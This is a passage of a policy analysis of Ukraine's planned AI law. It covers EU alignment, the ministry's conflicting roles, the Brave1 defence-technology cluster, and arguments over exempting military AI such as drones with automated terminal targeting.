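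In March 2026 the Commission gave Ukraine its conditions for accession, which included aligning its AI legislation with EU standards. Ukraine's national programme for adopting EU law, approved in April, calls for a separate AI law, according to Sud.ua's *Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine Will Have Its Own Legal Framework* (2026). The working group on the bill first met in June, with more than 100 participants, including members of parliament, officials, NGOs and Ukrainian and foreign experts. They discussed the bill's concept and structure, so the work was still at an early stage six months before the deadline.

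Bornyakov was acting minister at the time, but there is little public evidence of his influence on the bill. Dev.ua's report attributed the statement that Ukraine was "ready for clear legislative rules" to the ministry, not to him. The Judicial and Legal Newspaper's coverage of the planned law that month cited Bornyakov only on AI as a tool for modernising the state. His only known views on the law's content are from earlier, when he said it should resemble the EU Act and take account of problems found in the sandbox. He left office on 16 July, about a month after the group's first meeting became public.

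Participants at that meeting also heard about preparations for a regulator, though Sud.ua does not report which body would do the job. The choice matters because the ministry develops and promotes AI while also preparing the rules for it. 24 Kanal's *Від цього залежить наше майбутнє* (2026) introduced a June interview with the ministry's new chief AI officer, Roman Kyslyi, as explaining why Ukraine could not afford caution in developing AI. That view may suit an official building a national language model, but a regulator sometimes has to insist on caution, including about the government's own systems. The Research Service recommends a single coordinating centre, with an independent data protection authority and sector regulators keeping their own powers. That would reduce the conflict of interest, provided the centre could overrule the ministry.

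Under Oksana Ferchuk, Bornyakov's successor, the ministry has continued to publish voluntary guidance. In October 2026 it issued recommendations for researchers, which it announced in *Штучний інтелект ніколи не стане співавтором* (2026). Ferchuk does not seem to have publicly stated a position on the bill.

Another ministry may legislate first in its own field. The Health Ministry has proposed risk-based requirements for medical AI and a ban on systems with unacceptable risk, according to Yurliga's *Використання ШІ в медицині планують врегулювати на законодавчому рівні*. Patients might then get binding protection before job applicants or borrowers. The general law's drafters would have to make sure that a hospital's diagnostic software did not face two different sets of risk categories.

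A complete draft law "On Artificial Intelligence" has been on the website Constitutionalist since May 2026. It covers both AI systems and general-purpose models, as the EU Act does. Nothing marks it as a government text, and it is probably one jurist's proposal.

Even if the ministry meets its deadline, the cabinet must approve the bill and parliament must pass it. Ukraine's data protection reform, whose main bill also follows EU law, has been slow. That bill, No. 8153, dates from October 2022. Parliament has accepted it as a basis for further work, but the Research Service still described the reform as unfinished in 2026. At a similar pace, an AI bill submitted in December 2026 would still be unfinished in 2030. The accession conditions could speed up the AI bill, though wanting to join the EU has not been enough to get the data protection law finished.

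### Too late, or too European?

That unfinished reform also matters before an AI law takes effect, because Rumiantsev relied on existing data protection law to protect people in the meantime. The Research Service argues that this law needs updating, including its rules on automated decisions, profiling and biometric data. It recommends reforming data protection before adopting the AI law, or at least at the same time. Otherwise, Ukraine could pass an AI law that formally matches the EU's but protects people poorly.

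The Research Service accepts codes and guidance as a useful transitional measure but objects to relying on them for long, because they do not protect everyone equally, create a full system of supervision or ensure that anyone answers for a violation. Rumiantsev would agree with most of this criticism. The two disagree about how much protection a limited law and a modest regulator could have given people sooner.

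Public opinion gives some support to those who wanted to move faster. In the Kantar survey, Ukrainians who wanted an AI law outnumbered those who opposed one by about three to one. Rumiantsev adds that support was 45% overall, 53% among people with above-average incomes and 51% among those with higher education. The reported figures cover whether a law is needed, not when, so someone content to wait until 2027 could have given the same answer as someone who wanted a law at once.

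In *International Approaches to AI Development and Principles of Responsibility for Use* (2025), lawyers at the Centre for Democracy and Rule of Law (CEDEM), which also helps run the voluntary code, call for a comprehensive national policy on AI in the security context, consistent with international standards and the rule of law. A civilian law copied from the EU would meet only part of that request.

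Others consider the gradual approach sensible. A research fellow quoted in European Pravda's *What regulatory changes in AI should Ukraine prepare for?* (2026) argued that introducing strict rules too early could stifle a growing industry, while ignoring European standards would cut companies off from an important market. In his view, a candidate country would have to align with those standards and could choose only when. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's review of the White Paper also linked the second stage to "Ukraine's overriding political goal of accession". Rumiantsev did not rank European integration above his other two goals, but the institute's description fits the events of 2026 better.

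Some critics, including Oleksii Kostenko, oppose copying the EU's rules and want a law written for Ukraine. Status's *Європейські закони про ШІ не підходять Україні* (2026) summarises their argument that the EU designed its rules for peaceful uses of AI and did not consider the challenges of war. The ministry's planned law would already exclude defence, so this objection matters mainly for civilian systems that also serve wartime needs.

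Under the EU's instructions of April 2024, Ukraine has little room to replace the Act's requirements, but it can add to them. Italy did so in a law that took effect in October 2025, which the Research Service describes as largely consistent with the EU Act, with further rules for particular sectors. For example, Italian employers must tell workers when they use AI in hiring or evaluation, and AI may assist medical staff but not replace them. Any rules Ukraine added for its own circumstances would give a small regulator more to enforce.

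## What has Bornyakov said about AI in the war, and why is defence exempt?

Ukraine's voluntary AI code excludes weapons, and so would its planned AI law, because the ministry believes national limits would bind Ukraine and not Russia. Rumiantsev makes that argument in the White Paper, and Fedorov supports it in the foreword. Bornyakov does not seem to have argued for the exemption in public. His remarks on the war are mostly about getting new weapons, some of which use AI, from small companies to the front quickly.

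### How Brave1 connects inventors, soldiers and money

Much of that work runs through the Brave1 cluster, which the ministry launched on 26 April 2023. In an interview with The Record later that year, *Ukraine's deputy minister of digital transformation on building a military tech sector*, Bornyakov said that five or six government bodies took part, including the ministries of defence, economy and strategic industries, and that his own ministry coordinated them. Glavcom also names the National Security and Defence Council among the founders.

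An inventor applies on a single online platform, where every agency the idea might affect gives its opinion. Brave1 can pay for a prototype. The state requires certification before it buys a weapon, and a product that officials consider a top priority gets a fast track through that process. Battalions at the front test the product and report back, the developer adjusts it, and mass production follows if it works. Bornyakov described the earlier situation as chaos, in which one unit might use a drone successfully while the general staff did not know it existed.

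In June 2023, Brave1 had 100 million hryvnias ($2.7 million) for grants but had not yet paid any out, according to Defense One's *Ukraine War Could Last a Decade, Top Ukrainian Official Says* (2023). Компьютерное Обозрение's *Brave1 вже профінансував українські defense-розробки на 6,2 млрд грн* reported that by mid-September 2026 it had awarded more than 1,000 grants worth 6.2 billion hryvnias. In August, Glavcom had given official figures of 750 grants and 3.7 billion hryvnias. Those figures were probably already out of date, since Brave1 was considering only about 40 applications a week and could hardly have approved another 250 in six weeks.

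Ordinary grants range from 500,000 to 8 million hryvnias and cover 53 priority areas, according to Delo.ua's *Brave1 запускає нові гранти для українських defense tech-розробників*. Larger competitions offer up to 75 million for air-to-air missiles and 100 million for radars, as *Міноборони, Мінцифри та Brave1 запускають грантові конкурси на розробку керованих ракет* reported in the autumn.

Purchases involve far more money than grants. Military units bought drones worth over 35 billion hryvnias in one year through Brave1 Market, an online shop for weapons, according to РБК-Україна's *Гриценюк залишає Brave1*. The Irish Times' *A drone-maker in Lviv* (2025) describes how units earn points for hitting enemy targets and can spend them on the site. They can also order drones customised on about 17 parameters, according to LB.ua's *На Brave1 Market додали можливість замовити дрони під індивідуальні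 задачі* (2026). Soldiers' choices therefore strongly influence which companies grow. This is a good way to find weapons that work, but the points give units more reason to want a drone that hits its target than one that lets its operator call off an attack.

Brave1's network had more than 2,500 companies and 5,000 products in August 2026, according to official data. These totals cover all defence technology and include products at every stage of development. Andrii Hrytseniuk, then Brave1's chief executive, told dev.ua that some funded start-ups never deliver what they promised and that Brave1 has had to sue them. Bornyakov seems to see a similar weakness. When he became head of the supervisory board that August, he said he wanted more prototypes to lead to serial contracts.

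Bornyakov used to coordinate ministries and now supervises the Brave1 cluster. He said his new job is to keep its strategic focus, ask the right questions and demand results. Others manage it day to day. Since Hrytseniuk left in October, the operations director, Iryna Zabolotna, has concentrated on developing the cluster during the transition.

### Bornyakov on drones and automatic targeting

In the 2023 interview with The Record, Bornyakov argued that Ukraine would lose if it tried to match Russia's larger army soldier for soldier. It therefore needed solutions in which "a machine fights instead of a human", or which at least kept its soldiers out of danger. His example was a machine gun with automatic targeting, mounted on a wheeled platform that drives forward while the operator stays in a trench. He said certification took about two months instead of the usual three to five years, and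 the first few dozen were already at the front.

He also described an AI system for locking on to targets, which he said Russian drones already had and Ukrainian engineers were working to deliver. An operator flies the drone, finds a target and locks on to it. About three kilometres away, the drone switches to a fully automated mode and finishes the attack alone. Jamming the radio link then has no effect, because the drone no longer uses it.

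In this design a person still chooses the target, but may be unable to change the decision afterwards. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour would need almost two minutes to cover three kilometres. If a civilian car stopped beside the target in that time, the operator could intervene only if the link still worked and the drone still accepted commands. When Bornyakov spoke of saving lives, he meant those of Ukrainian soldiers. He did not discuss cases like this one or propose a rule about when a human must approve an attack.

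Other officials have spoken more directly about autonomy. In July 2025 Fedorov said the aim was to use remote operation wherever possible and "eventually implement autonomy", according to RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield*. He wanted operators to be able to control battlefield drones from any Ukrainian city, partly because a Russian unit was hunting drone operators near the front. Danylo Tsvok, an official working on battlefield AI, told AP (2026) in April that the goal was efficiency, not "100% autonomy". President Zelensky had recently said ground robots supported more than 20,000 missions in three months, many of them evacuations and supply runs.

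The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, found in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that full autonomy was still an aspiration. It found significant progress on partial autonomy, especially in the air, but human oversight remained critical in decisions to attack. Bornyakov's target lock fits that description because it automates the last part of the flight and leaves the choice of target to a person.

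### Ukraine as an exporter of weapons

At the Defense One Tech Summit in June 2023, Bornyakov said that once the war ended, "probably a decade from now", Ukraine could become one of the world's leading countries in defence equipment. He wanted to cut the time needed to field a new technology to as little as three months. The ministry had two funds with about $50 million each in foreign capital, but most well-known investment funds refused to invest in defence.

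Bornyakov told The Record that Ukraine hoped eventually to have ten private defence companies worth more than $1 billion each, and he credited deregulation with making this possible. The state had limited a private company's profit margin on military products to 1%, and it raised the limit to 25%. Companies had also needed mass production to get insurance, and insurance to start mass production. These were sensible things to change, but none of them concerned the safety of AI, so someone could support all these changes and still want a drone's targeting software tested before soldiers use it.

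In *Why Ukraine needs smart technological self-sufficiency* (2026), Bornyakov, then acting minister, counted more than 500 drone companies, up from seven in 2022, and more than 200 developers of ground robots. He warned that these companies and developers still depended on imported batteries and night-vision sensors. He wanted Ukraine to own the underlying technology and to build weapons through joint ventures, such as one in which the German company Quantum Systems makes AI-enabled drones with Ukrainian partners. He also wrote that foreign servers must not process critical defence data.

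Raising money has become somewhat easier since 2023. Brave International, a scheme for developing defence technology with foreign partners, had raised more than €100 million by June 2026, according to Delo.ua's *Україна запускає Brave International*. In November Brave1 announced a platform where weapons makers can describe their products and say how much investment they want, according to LB.ua's *Brave1 запускає інвестиційну платформу для інвесторів та виробників озброєння* (2026).

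### The argument for exempting defence

In the White Paper, Rumiantsev justifies the exemption by arguing that national limits on military AI would "only put our country in a less favorable position compared to the aggressor", because Russia would not adopt them. He concludes that states can ensure responsible military use only through international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. This would require a new convention or additions to existing ones, with an effective way to check that states comply. Fedorov is blunter in his foreword, writing "We should not limit such AI products" without mentioning international law.

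The exemption is consistent with the EU AI Act, which excludes systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes under Article 2. The Act's preamble explains that defence is largely a matter for the member states, and that international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

The EU AI Act excludes military AI but leaves national governments free to regulate it, whereas Rumiantsev argues against national limits too. The Act is therefore a good precedent for keeping weapons out of a general AI law, but not for leaving them without any domestic rules.

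### Which rules would help Russia?

Rumiantsev's argument is convincing for some rules. If Ukraine banned the target lock that Bornyakov described, Russia could jam Ukrainian drones while its own continued to their targets. The ban would endanger Ukrainian soldiers without restraining Russia.

Other rules would burden Ukraine little or even help it. If the state required developers to test whether their software can tell a Ukrainian vehicle from a Russian one, Ukraine would benefit whatever Russia did. In GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, an interviewee describes human control as "more like a safety measure", because object recognition has gone wrong in practice. Requiring developers to record such failures and share them with each other would probably improve Ukrainian weapons.

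Certification is a domestic rule that already delays weapons, but Ukraine keeps it because soldiers need equipment that works. Adding a check of the AI would extend this procedure. The ministry could reply that every test takes time, which is a serious objection in a war. Two extra weeks would lengthen the turret's two-month certification by about a quarter, and soldiers might die waiting for it. That is a reason to keep tests short, or to rely on reporting failures after a weapon is in use.

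An unenforceable code like the civilian one would not put Ukraine at a legal disadvantage, yet the ministry has not explained why weapons makers should not have one. GZERO Media's interviewee says Ukraine has a shared vision for military AI but no official strategy, legislation or regulation.

The same interviewee finds it contradictory to promise compliance with international laws "which don't exist" while letting anyone in the country develop autonomous weapons. This criticism is only partly fair, because although no treaty deals specifically with AI weapons, the general law of war applies to them. That law forbids attacks on civilians, and Ukraine must obey it even when Russia does not.

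Under Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, to which Ukraine is a party, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must itself determine whether international law would prohibit its use. For an AI weapon, the state has to find out how the software behaves and whether soldiers can use it lawfully. Rumiantsev leaves out this kind of national procedure, although his preferred solution partly depends on it.

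A new convention may also be a long way off. Russia voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, and no state can be forced to join a treaty. If Russia stayed out or cheated, Ukraine would face the same disadvantage Rumiantsev sees in national rules. He recognises the problem by asking for effective oversight but does not explain how it would work against a state that refuses inspection.

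The exemption also has no end date. Rumiantsev justifies it by citing the full-scale invasion, but Bornyakov expects the industry to keep growing after the war. Drones sold abroad in peacetime would not give Ukraine an advantage over Russia at the front, so the exemption would need a different justification.

### Systems with military and civilian uses

Much of the technology that Brave1 supports could have civilian uses. According to TechRadar's *Brave1 and the open source future of war*, its fields include navigation and demining, and its Dataroom, backed by the American data company Palantir, gives developers battlefield video and thermal images for training targeting models. A company could train software for the army to track people on thermal cameras and later sell it to the police.

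The EU AI Act's military exemption covers only systems used "exclusively" for military purposes. The Act therefore applies to a system sold for both military and civilian purposes, and to a military system later used for civilian purposes or law enforcement. The police in this example would have to follow the rules even though the software began as a weapon component.

Rumiantsev instead exempts AI systems "in the defence sector", without defining the sector. The phrase could mean systems with a military purpose, or everything a defence company makes. The second reading would exempt surveillance software because of who built it. Ukraine's drafters could prevent this by copying the EU's wording, which would not restrict any weapon.

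### The testing-ground warning and the case for a wartime law

On 2 July 2026 the embassy of the Sovereign Order of Malta, a Catholic humanitarian order, held a conference in Kyiv on AI in Ukraine's humanitarian crisis. In *Ukraine Shouldn't Be AI Testing Ground, Order of Malta Warns*, Makarevych (2026) reports that participants considered AI important for tasks such as demining, health care and assessing war damage, but warned that Ukraine must not become a playground for unethical experiments.

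The warning came from a discussion of aid and reconstruction, so it is weak evidence of opposition to the defence exemption. It is more relevant to the gap in civilian law. A displaced person who receives mental health support from a chatbot may be unable to refuse an experimental product.

The government openly offers Ukraine as a place to test military technology. Bornyakov's 2026 article promotes Test in Ukraine, a platform through which foreign partners can try their technology in real conditions. By November, Euronews's *Война ускоряет внедрение ИИ в Украине* (2026) described the country in its headline as a testing ground for new military technology. Ukraine has good reasons to do this, because its army gets early access to equipment and learns what works. Soldiers and civilians near the front still bear the risk if a foreign company's software fails. Bornyakov's article does not mention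 limits on what companies may test or who is responsible for an accident.

Kostenko, the legal scholar who opposes copying the EU's rules, wants the war to shape Ukraine's AI law. In August 2026 ZN.UA reported his argument that Ukraine has experience Europe lacks, including in guiding drones and defending against Russian attacks. He proposes building the law around "defensive acceleration", an idea from Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. The idea is that a country should develop technologies that make defence cheaper and more effective than attack. If an AI-guided interceptor costs a few thousand dollars and the missile it destroys costs a million, attacking becomes much less worthwhile.

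Interceptors make economic sense even if it takes ten of them, at $3,000 each, to stop one missile, because the defender would spend $30,000 against the attacker's $1 million. But "defensive AI" is hard to define in law, because software that guides an interceptor towards a missile may also help guide a drone towards a car. The definition would have to depend on how people use a system, which its developer cannot fully control.

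The idea seems better suited to deciding what the state pays for. Brave1 already does some of this. It has funded 12 of 22 teams developing interceptors against jet-powered Shahed attack drones, according to РБК-Україна.
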